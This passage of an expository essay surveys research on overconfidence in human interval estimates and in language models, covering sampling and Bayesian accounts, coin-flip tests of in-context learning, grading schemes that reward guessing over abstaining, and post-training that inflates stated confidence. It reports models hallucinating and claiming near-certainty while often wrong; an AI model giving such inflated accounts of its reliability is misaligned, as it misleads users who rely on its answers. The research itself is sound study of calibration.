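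The adjustment is also fairly weak. The estimates of *b* lie between 0.24 and 0.35, so the prior favors extreme probabilities. With *b* = 0.29, someone who recalls three wet days out of three will say 92%. Whether that is overconfident depends on how often events in the person's life are nearly certain or nearly impossible. Sundh and colleagues note that the estimates are close to the best fit for the probabilities people express in everyday language, where *b* is about 0.27.

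### Why the prior does not widen intervals

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a later version of the model, adds the assumption that each item that comes to mind depends on the one before. This dependence reduces the information in a sample. In simulations, the effective sample size averaged about 17% of the number of items drawn, so 30 related items contained about as much information as five independent ones.

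In this model, people choosing between two options stop sampling once one option has a sufficient lead. If the required lead is two and the first two samples agree, a flat prior gives 75% confidence, whereas a naive count would give 100%. If it takes 100 samples to reach a score of 51 to 49, confidence is 51%.

The prior in both models contains very little knowledge about the subject. Sundh and colleagues describe it as insensitive to the details of the question. It can even depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose a person samples three forecasts for the coming week, and Sunday is the hottest day in all of them. With a flat prior over "Sunday" and "not Sunday", the probability that Sunday will be hottest is 80%. With a flat prior over the seven days, it is 40%. People's judgments do depend on the number of options in this way, even though the number of days in a week provides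 no information about the weather.

The bigger difficulty with a question like the population of Burma is that, in the autocorrelated version, the prior corrects probability judgments but not the intervals people produce. A person with five samples gives the second-lowest and fourth-lowest as the ends of a "60%" interval. A new value could land in any of six positions relative to the samples, and only two of them are inside that interval, so coverage is 33%.

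The right correction for an interval depends on the shape of the distribution. A proportion always lies between 0 and 1, and adding a few imaginary successes and failures to the sample makes the estimate less extreme whatever the subject. Intervals for heights and for city populations need different amounts of widening, because a single city can be a hundred times larger than the rest. The best-developed psychological theory of compensation therefore makes the same prediction as the naive sampling model about the intervals that people produce.

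### Coin flips in a prompt

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Several theorists have argued that this amounts to approximate Bayesian updating. If they are right, models already combine a prior from pretraining with the evidence in the prompt, as the compensation view requires. Coin flips are a convenient test of this because the beta formula gives the correct answer after any sequence.

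In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that small open models gave to heads. Before seeing any flips, every model favored heads. Telling models without instruction training how often the coin lands on heads made almost no difference, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Showing actual flips worked better. Three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although even 100 did not close the gap completely.

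Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models update broadly as Bayes' rule requires and that most of the error comes from bad priors. But in one test, where the coin landed on heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50, ordinary Bayesian updating did not match the models' predictions. Matching them required an extra parameter, γ, that gives earlier flips less weight. Each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by γ. The best-fitting values of γ for eight models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

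Forgetting at that rate keeps the effective sample small. The total weight of the evidence cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so a model given 100 flips behaves as if it had been given between one and eleven. The prior loses weight along with the old flips. For the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, γ was 0.47. Starting from a flat prior, an updater with that value would put 95% on heads after three heads in a row, where the correct answer is 80%. Forgetting makes sense when a coin's bias changes, so these values may exaggerate how much the models forget when the bias is steady.

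*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on coins with a constant bias. The models saw 100 flips, and their predictions were compared with those of a Bayesian with a flat prior. The larger models distinguished better between coins of different bias, but they often overshot, moving towards 0 or 1 when the Bayesian answer was still moderate. The smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5. Size had made little difference in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, but those models had at most 12 billion parameters and came from an older family.

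How the coin flips were presented also mattered, though it shouldn't matter to a Bayesian. Samanta and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model the same kind of flips in messages of different lengths. Its average distance from the Bayesian answer was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten, and 18 with all 100 in one message. All the models in these coin experiments are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

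### The martingale test

One can also test a model's predictions for consistency without assuming a specific prior. In a drug trial where 50 of 100 patients have reported their results, one could ask a model for the probability that the next patient will recover. Or one could have the model generate results for another 25 patients, add them to the prompt, and then ask. The simulated results contain no new information, so the second answer, averaged over many repetitions, should equal the first. This is the martingale property, and any Bayesian must satisfy it when the order of the patients doesn't matter.

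*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the test to models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The data were coin flips, numbers from a normal distribution, and short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. After 50 observed flips, most models passed if they generated only 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. When the models generated 100 more, their predictions drifted more often. With 100 numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient descriptions. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

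Passing the test would not have shown that a model allows for small samples. A naive sampler who has seen three heads in three flips is certain that the next flip will be heads. After inventing a long run of further flips, all heads, this person is still certain. The naive sampler passes because the average prediction never changes.

In a more relevant measurement, Falck and colleagues had models continue a series of fair coin flips many times, then estimated the coin's bias from each continuation. The spread of these estimates indicates how unsure a model is about the coin, and under Bayesian inference it should shrink at a known rate as the number of observed flips grows. GPT-3.5's spread was too small when it had seen only a few flips, which is the overconfidence that the naive sampling model predicts. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian pattern. Falck and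 colleagues suggest that instruction training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin flips.

### From a list of numbers to a range

In *Density estimation with LLMs*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment similar to the example of the four heights. They gave models such as Llama 2 up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn from one distribution, with no instructions, and calculated the probability that the model assigned to every possible next number. These probabilities form a full predictive distribution, from which one could read a range for any level of confidence.

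When the prompt contained very few numbers, the predicted distribution was almost uniform between 0 and 100. A 90% range would have run from about 5 to 95, which is about as far from naive sampling as possible. As the list grew, the predictions converged on the true distribution.

Liu and colleagues could imitate much of this behavior with kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method that places a bump over each observed number and adds up the bumps. The width of the bumps allows for values that the sample missed. A naive sampler makes no such allowance, so its bumps would have no width. Statisticians make the bumps wide when data are scarce and narrow them as data accumulate. The version that fitted Llama 2 best also adapted their width and shape.

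A model's token probabilities can make a sensible allowance for a small sample, but the ranges that models write out in words have been overconfident in tests. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals for statistics such as the prevalence of a disease, and the intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time. The models had to answer from memory, with no list of numbers to work from. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), models looked up evidence before forecasting quantities, but their 90% intervals still covered only 62–79% of the outcomes.

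### Knowledge has to enter the judgment as a prior

Knowledge can compensate for a small sample only if the person or model making the estimate uses it as a prior, by recalling how much such quantities vary and weighing that against the sample. When asked, a model may give the standard deviation of women's heights as about 7 cm, yet still base a range on only the four heights in the prompt.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) separated the two steps by asking six models for priors on 178 statistics that are unlikely to appear in any text, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. On average, the models' best guesses were about as accurate as an estimate from five randomly chosen people, companies or job postings.

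The researchers then used Bayes' rule to combine the priors of one model, o4-mini, with real data. With five observations, the resulting estimate was closer to the truth in about 70% of cases than an estimate from the same data with an uninformative prior. With 30 observations, the advantage persisted for companies and salaries, but for health statistics the estimate using the model's prior was closer only about half the time. The model's stored knowledge was therefore useful when evidence was scarce, at least when the researchers combined it with the data themselves.

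That result concerns accuracy. Good calibration also requires a prior of the right width, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. The problem doesn't seem to be an inability to express beliefs as priors. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model given no information about a coin proposed a flat prior. When given a confident belief that the coin was strongly biased towards heads, it proposed a prior centered on a 90% chance of heads.

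The difficulty may be that the spread models give their predictions reflects only sampling error. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tends to give a standard deviation of 0.1 when asked to predict the correlation between two variables. That is roughly the sampling error of a correlation in a study of 100 people, and it makes no allowance for other unknowns, such as which country the data come from.

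Knowledge can also be about a different population from the one sampled. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) found that many of the priors language models suggested for a heart disease dataset were overconfident. In that dataset, 46% of people had heart disease, far more than in the general population, so priors that suit the general population may not have suited the data.

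Even when a prompt contains the relevant background knowledge, a model may not use it. In another *BayesBench* experiment, Samanta and colleagues gave models descriptions of four types of film viewer, including each type's share of users and average ratings of 50 films. The models then saw one user's ratings and had to identify the user's type and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Telling a model to assume that the user belonged to the type it had just picked could help, though the predictions still fell short of the Bayesian ones. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the Bayesian calculation used the full distribution of ratings for each type and the models had only the averages.

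## The view that overconfidence comes from what answers are rewarded for

According to the third view, overconfidence comes mainly from a preference for definite answers. Someone who asks a friend how many countries belong to the United Nations would rather hear "about 190" than "between 50 and 300", which is safer but nearly useless. Listeners, examiners and the developers of language models all reward definite answers, so people and models give them, however much they know and however many cases they have considered.

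### Why a narrow wrong range can beat a wide right one

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A wide range is more likely to be right but gives the listener less information. In one of their studies, people compared two estimates of the number of UN members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", after learning that the true figure was 159. 90% preferred the first, although only the second contains 159.

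Listeners also react to a forecast's informativeness sooner than to its accuracy, because they can tell at once whether it is precise but may wait months to find out whether it was right.

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) studied the ranges people give as estimates. Three groups of 43 or 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and chose how precise to be (a century, a decade, a single year). The second gave 95% ranges, knowing that only 5% of them should miss the correct answer. The third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error.

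Coverage was 55% in the casual group, 43% in the 95% group and 45% in the plus-or-minus group. The casual group's figure falls to 46% without the answers that spanned the whole scale and so couldn't miss. The widths of the ranges did not differ significantly between the groups, even though one group had to be 95% sure and another was chatting with a friend.

People took account of their own ignorance, since they gave wider ranges on questions where their errors were larger, but the ranges were still far too narrow. To reach 95% coverage, the median person in the 95% group would have had to make every range 17 times as wide, and even the best person 5 times. For example, widening a range of 200–260 million for the US population by a factor of 5 gives 80–380 million, and widening it by a factor of 17 gives a range that starts below zero.

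The conflict is worst when people know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) point out that people with moderate knowledge can usually find an answer precise enough to be useful and vague enough to be safe, but that no such answer exists for people with poor knowledge. Their participants could be as vague as they liked, yet they often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, particularly when they knew little. When the researchers allowed "don't know" as an answer, participants could use it to escape the conflict.

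### Ranges as guesses

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that narrow ranges can be reasonable answers to the question as people interpret it. Suppose three candidates have a 45%, a 35% and a 20% chance of winning an election. If a friend asks who will win, it makes sense to name the favorite, even though that guess is more likely wrong than right. On their account, most everyday questions about uncertain matters are requests for a guess like this, and people interpret a request for a 90% range the same way.

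People asked to give a range for a population can be more informative by narrowing it, because a narrower range rules out more possibilities. This doesn't apply when they are asked how likely a given range is to be right, since "60%" rules out exactly as many alternatives as "95%". So the wish to be informative narrows the ranges people produce but doesn't distort their evaluations. This is a rival explanation for the gap between interval production and interval evaluation. Hansson and colleagues attributed that gap to small samples.

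Dorst and Mandelkern cite several experiments in support. In one, people's 99% ranges were not detectably wider than their 75% ranges. In another, people who had given ten 90% ranges estimated, on average, that only about six contained the true value. In a third, 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when people stated the range directly, but 57% of the time when they answered separate questions about its lower and upper limits.

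Some of the evidence also fits the sampling view. The students in the experiment by Hansson and colleagues widened their ranges when asked for more confidence, as that view predicts. The estimate of six in ten is also consistent with it. When people look back after ten questions, they may well think of different cases, and a naive sampler with four fresh items would expect about 54% of the ranges to be right.

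The strongest reply to the guessing account is that researchers tell people how often they may miss, and people miss far more often anyway. When asked for 90% ranges, which should miss one time in ten, people give ranges that miss more than half the time. In the group that Yaniv and Foster told to expect 5% misses, 57% of the ranges missed. They describe an older experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, in which 42% of students' 98% ranges missed, and report that people don't seem to widen their ranges even after warnings. Someone who understands the instruction and still gives such narrow ranges is making a mistake, even if narrow ranges work well in conversation.

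Dorst accepts that this could be a local mistake but thinks it an understandable one. The habit is largely automatic, and most experiments give people little reason to override it. Paying people for coverage alone wouldn't help, because they could simply give enormous ranges. A payment scheme that rewards honest 90% ranges charges one unit for each unit of width, plus 20 units for each unit by which the true value falls outside. Raising the upper limit by one unit then costs one unit for certain and saves 20 if the value lies above the new limit. The cost equals the expected saving when there is a 5% chance that the value lies above it. The same is true of the lower limit, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side and 90% inside.

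If people gave much wider ranges under this scheme, with the same knowledge and the same few cases in mind, that would support the reward explanation. Naive samplers believe their ranges already cover 90%, so they would have little reason to widen them. The reward view also predicts the most overconfidence in people with a strong need for closure (a wish for definite answers), while the sampling view predicts it in people with a short memory span.

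### Why a model gains by guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

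*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how scoring models by accuracy can favor the less trustworthy one. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the scores can encourage guessing even if nobody trains a model on the tests.

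The proposed remedy is to penalize errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*), the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering. A model that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points on average and should abstain. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. Giving 75% credit for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

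Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty for wrong answers in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When they stated the penalty, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's stored knowledge had not changed, so its earlier score partly reflected how willing it was to guess.

A simple way to reduce errors is to have a model answer a question twice and abstain if the answers disagree. When four leading models of late 2025 did this, errors fell in all four, but so did accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

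Better retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing is still rewarded whenever a search finds nothing useful. Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, score wrong answers differently from abstentions, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few such tests can outweigh all the others.

Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model guesses, but not why it then claims to be 99% sure. Under such grading, "March 14, 1% sure" scores the same as "March 14, 99% sure", so the inflated figure is neither rewarded nor discouraged. Explaining it also requires an account of how models learn to state confidence.

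### Facts that appear once in the training data

Some errors arise before anyone grades an answer. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala proved that pretraining leads to errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. Their result doesn't depend on the model's design or on mistakes in the training text.

The proof uses an old statistical method. Suppose a body of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. Then the chance that the next mention will be of someone new is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A model that imitates the text will give birthdays for new people about as often as the text does, but it has no information about those dates, so it will nearly always be wrong.

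The 2025 version extends the result to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of examples whose question is answered only once in the data, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and *δ* measures a kind of miscalibration. With a billion examples, the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point. So if *s* is 20%, a model with a *δ* near zero will be wrong at least 19% of the time.

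Calibration here has an unusual meaning, measured by *δ*, which is small when answers the model gives a probability above a certain threshold are about as common in its output as in the training text. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but *δ* would be large because its output would no longer resemble the training text.

The bound therefore guarantees errors but not overconfidence. A model that gave each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 would almost always name the wrong date, yet its token probabilities would be perfectly calibrated. The original framework also takes only limited account of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework counts a model trained on Wikipedia as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

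Adding data lowers the bound only if it lowers the share of facts that appear once. Suppose 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people who are mentioned once, and the text then grows to 2,000 mentions. If the new text is like the old, some of those 200 people will be mentioned again and the share will tend to fall, though slowly if most people are obscure. But if 50 of them are mentioned again and the new text introduces 250 people with one mention each, 400 of the 2,000 mentions will concern people who appear once, and the share will still be 20%. The text will then contain many more birthdays, but the model will be just as likely to be asked about a person the text doesn't mention.

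After pretraining, a model can learn to avoid these errors by abstaining, even without more knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, calls it a misconception that only larger models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucinations.

### How later training can damage calibration

Pretraining rewards calibrated token probabilities. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a token is right 70% of the time and the model gives it 70%, with the remaining 30% on a single alternative, the average penalty is 0.61. If the model gives it 99% instead, the average penalty rises to 1.39, because the penalty is so large when the alternative comes next.

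Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, often uses other rewards. The classic example is GPT-4. Charts in OpenAI's 2023 report on the model show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably worse calibrated after reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs over others). Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts to support their argument.

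*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three families of small open models that answered in their own words. In the Olmo2 family, whose developers publish the model after each stage of training, every stage of post-training made calibration worse.

Tan and colleagues then used the pretrained versions of the models to calculate token probabilities for the post-trained models' answers. The answers stayed the same, so accuracy couldn't change. On TriviaQA, the expected calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo2.

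This is good evidence that post-training can make a model overconfident without removing the information needed for better calibration. But on three other sets of factual questions, the error with the pretrained probabilities was still 0.16–0.32. Undoing the effects of post-training apparently isn't enough when questions are hard. Part of the remaining error may come from the measure, which averages the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, including easy ones.

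### Learning from a teacher that has the solution

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, offer an explanation for inflated confidence figures. They studied on-policy distillation, a form of post-training in which a student model learns from a teacher's assessment of the student's own answers. In their experiments the teacher is the same model as the student, but it also receives extra material, such as a correct solution. Training works as follows:

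1. The student receives a question and writes an answer, followed by a confidence figure.
2. The teacher receives the question and the extra material, and calculates how probable each token of the student's output is.
3. Training shifts the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, for the confidence figure as well as for the answer.

Suppose the student gets one type of question right 40% of the time, and the teacher, with the solution at hand, gets it right 95% of the time. The teacher's confidence should then be 95%, but if the student learns to state the same figure without becoming more accurate, it is overconfident by 55 percentage points. The answers it learns may well be better, so capability can improve without calibration improving.

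Zhang and colleagues prove that the student can't work out the teacher's confidence from the question alone, and that the extra material makes the teacher's probabilities more concentrated on average, so imitating the teacher pushes the student towards certainty. The target for confidence is too high on average because developers choose material that helps. If the material were sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading, the teacher's success rate could average out to the student's.

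On this account, the student expresses confidence that would suit a model with more evidence. The cause is a training target, as in the third view, but the target is wrong because the evidence available in training differs from the evidence available in use.

The measurements support only part of this account. Before distillation, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 90% confidence and 31% accuracy on a set of chemistry questions. After one form of distillation, it averaged 97% confidence and 49% accuracy. In all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, accuracy rose more than confidence, so the gap between them shrank, although they write that distillation makes overconfidence worse. The models were also severely overconfident before distillation, so much of the problem must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from earlier post-training.

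Zhang and colleagues also gave the chemistry questions to twelve leading models of 2025 and early 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 80.2% | +7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 87.4% | +15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 99.7% | +28 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4% | 92.9% | +22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 60.8% | −3 |
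| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.9% | 98.9% | +36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 98.4% | +37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.0% | 97.9% | +38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 100.0% | +42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.7% | 100.0% | +43 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 47.6% | 97.4% | +50 |

The table doesn't show the "scaling law of miscalibration" that Zhang and colleagues describe, by which they mean that greater capability doesn't cure overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model, had no net overconfidence, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. But many of the others, including all four Gemini models, assigned 98–100% confidence to their answers while getting only 57–72% right.

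The most useful comparisons are between models with similar accuracy. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both answered about 63% of the same questions correctly, yet their gaps differ by 39 points. Knowledge of chemistry and the supplied evidence can hardly explain that difference. Training seems the most likely explanation, but the developers don't publish enough about their methods to show whether distillation, rewards or something else is responsible.

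### Changing the reward while knowledge stays the same

If rewards are the main cause of overconfidence, changing them should fix calibration even when knowledge and evidence stay the same. Zhang and colleagues' correction to distillation comes close to testing this. The student attempts each training question eight times, and a program checks how many attempts are right. If five are right, 0.625 replaces the stated confidence in both the student's output and the teacher's material. The student still learns how to answer from the teacher, but its confidence targets now come from its own accuracy.

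The correction improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. After one form of distillation, Qwen3-8B got 66% of a set of tool-use tasks right, with a calibration error of 0.30. With the correction, it got 71% right and the error was 0.13. On the chemistry questions, accuracy was about 80% with or without the correction, and the calibration error fell only from 0.16 to 0.14. Eight attempts were about enough. With four or fewer, the model remained overconfident, partly because fewer attempts give coarser targets (a single attempt can only give 0 or 1).

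The habit carried over only partly to new subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool use with another form of distillation and tested it on chemistry. Its calibration error was 0.36 with the correction and 0.60 without it.

A more direct approach is to change the reward itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the usual reward for a right answer with the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the average reward is

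$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]$$

For any given *p*, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if its stated confidence is 60%, and 0.20 if it is 100%. With the ordinary reward, the average would be 0.60 at any stated confidence. When *q* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², so answers that are more likely to be right still get a higher average reward.

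Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration, while their version improved it substantially and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions not used in training. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on two models and two kinds of task, it had a lower calibration error than ordinary reinforcement learning in all four cases, but its accuracy was 4–9 points lower. They were comparing it with their own method, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller when the method's inventors tune it.

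These results support the prediction that training can change a model's confidence without giving it more knowledge or evidence, but they don't prove that bad rewards caused the overconfidence. A model that treats small samples naively could also learn from a calibration reward to lower its confidence by the right amount. The reward would then be teaching the model to compensate for an error that originally came from the small sample.

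## Whether experience or expertise cures overconfidence in people

If short-term memory limits a judgment to a handful of items, people who learn more about a subject should make better guesses but give intervals as overconfident as before. If knowledge can compensate for a small sample, they should also learn how much the cases vary and give wide enough intervals. The reward view predicts little change, because learning about a subject doesn't make listeners like vague answers more. Psychologists have tested these predictions by training people on invented facts and by comparing professionals with outsiders.

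### Doubling the training

In *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints* (2004), Hansson, Juslin and Winman taught 26 people the incomes of 136 fictitious companies. Each company belonged to one of five invented regions, which could serve as a cue, as "in Asia" does for Burma. Half the participants had 272 training trials with feedback, and half had 544. Everyone then gave a best guess and 50%, 80% and "100%" intervals for the companies' incomes.

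The people with more training gave more correct best guesses (*p* = 0.03), so they had learned more, but they were no better calibrated. Both groups were overconfident, and the naive sampling model fitted both groups' data best with a sample of five.

The result fits the idea that short-term memory is the limit, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate improvement in calibration from the extra training. With 13 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is larger than one standard deviation, which is a very big effect in psychology.

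The test also used the same companies as the training. Someone who remembers a company's exact income can easily give a range that contains it, so recall alone should have made the better-trained group's ranges correct somewhat more often, even if the group was no better at inferring the incomes it didn't remember. Either that gain was too small to see or something offset it. The average width of the ranges differed between the groups, which suggests that something else did change. The model did not predict this difference, since people who sample the same number of items should give equally wide ranges on average.

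### Memory span and the need for closure

In three experiments published in 2008, the same researchers compared intervals with probability judgments. Practice quickly reduced overconfidence in probability judgments, but even extensive practice hardly affected overconfidence in intervals.

*Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation* (Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler, 2016) describes a study of differences between people. Participants learned facts about invented companies, then gave a best guess and an 80% interval for each. A correct best guess showed that they had remembered the figure. Participants who could hold more digits in mind were less overconfident, but the share of figures they had remembered made no difference. We would expect this if short-term memory determines how many items people use to form an interval.

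The strongest predictor of overconfidence was how much participants' correctly recalled figures varied. The half of participants whose recalled figures varied least were almost twice as overconfident as the other half. A person who remembers only medium-sized companies will draw narrow samples, however good their short-term memory is. Learning about a few very large and very small companies might therefore help more than learning about many average ones, although nobody in this comparison was assigned to remember either kind.

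Kaesler and colleagues then compared the sampling view with the reward view. They tested the digit span of 49 people and measured their need for closure with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". The participants also gave 80% intervals for 20 general-knowledge questions, and only 29% of these intervals contained the true value.

People with a stronger need for closure gave narrower intervals (a correlation of 0.40) and were more overconfident (0.32). Digit span had almost no correlation with overconfidence (−0.06). In a regression that included both traits, only the need for closure significantly predicted interval width. The equivalent regression for overconfidence was not significant overall.

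These results slightly favor the reward view, but the evidence against the sampling view is weaker than Kaesler and colleagues suggest. They ranked the intervals so that the widest had the lowest number, so their weak negative correlation of −0.27 links longer digit spans to wider intervals. The sampling view predicts that relationship, although they report it as running in the opposite direction to the prediction. The correlation falls just short of significance, and a sample of 49 people is too small to rule out either explanation.

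The two studies also measured different things. The digit test in the 2008 study combined simple repetition with a harder task of putting digits in order, and all the participants in that study learned the same invented facts. With general-knowledge questions, people differ in what they already know, and those differences could hide an effect of memory span.

An inflated view of oneself seems to matter less for intervals than for probability judgments. Hilton et al. (2011) found that people with more positive illusions, such as thinking themselves better than average, were more overconfident when they judged probabilities but not when they produced intervals for the same questions.

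### Experts and novices on each other's subjects

Comparing experts with novices is difficult because the two groups usually differ in age, education and other ways. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, avoided this problem by studying two groups that were each expert in one subject and ignorant of the other. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions, half about the university and half about the IT industry. They told participants to expect about four of their intervals to miss the correct answer.

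In each subject, ten questions asked for a percentage, such as the share of Americans who used online banking. The other ten asked for a quantity, such as the number of personal computers shipped in 2001. The results differed between the two kinds of question.

| Questions | Experts' coverage | Novices' coverage | Experts' errors | Experts' intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | Smaller | Narrower |
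| Quantities | 43% | 36% | Smaller | No reliable difference |

An error here is the distance from the middle of the interval, *m*, to the true value, *t*. An interval of width *g* contains the true value if

$$|t-m|\le \frac{g}{2}$$

If experts halve both their errors and the width of their intervals, their intervals will contain the truth as often as novices' do. For example, suppose an IT professional and a student estimate what share of the university's students in 2001 were graduate students. The true figure was 13.9%. The professional answers "15% to 35%", and the student, who is the expert on this question, answers "15% to 25%". The student's range is half as wide and its midpoint is about 6 points from the truth, compared with about 11 for the professional's, but both ranges miss the true figure.

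On percentage questions, the two effects nearly canceled out. Coverage differed by only three points, which was not statistically significant, so the experts knew more but were about as overconfident as the novices. This is consistent with the sampling view, in which a better cue leads people to a more uniform set of examples and so to a narrower range. It is equally consistent with the view that people use their extra knowledge to give more informative answers. It counts against the idea that experts automatically know the limits of their knowledge and widen their intervals to match.

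On quantity questions, experts made smaller errors but did not give reliably narrower intervals, so their intervals contained the true value more often. Greater knowledge reduced overconfidence by only about an eighth, from 54 points to 47 (*p* < 0.001).

McKenzie and colleagues regard the quantity questions as the exception. Most of the experts' advantage came from the students' poor results on questions about the IT industry, where the true values averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for questions about the university. They suspect that people struggle to make their intervals wide enough when the numbers are so large.

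That may be right, but percentages can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, which limits how far off a novice can be. Populations, costs and revenues have no such ceiling. The percentage questions may therefore understate how much expertise helps with the quantities people most often have to estimate.

Earlier studies had also found little benefit from expertise. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Russo and Schoemaker asked professionals in advertising, oil and money management about their own fields. The professionals' 90% and 95% intervals typically contained the true value 40–60% of the time, but the study had no novices for comparison. Önkal and colleagues compared experts with novices at forecasting exchange rates. The experts tended to make better point forecasts and were better at predicting whether a currency would rise or fall, but their 90% intervals contained the true value no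 more often than the novices' did. Coverage ranged from 40% to 56% across the two groups.

People overestimate how much expertise improves coverage. McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to another 136 students and asked how often the experts' and novices' intervals had contained the true value. The students correctly expected experts to give narrower intervals with smaller errors. But they also expected the experts' intervals to contain the true value 75% of the time and the novices' 48%, a gap of 27 points when the actual gap was three. They made the same mistake about fellow students who answered questions on their own university, which suggests that experts have the same illusion about themselves.

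### Why experience can improve probability judgments

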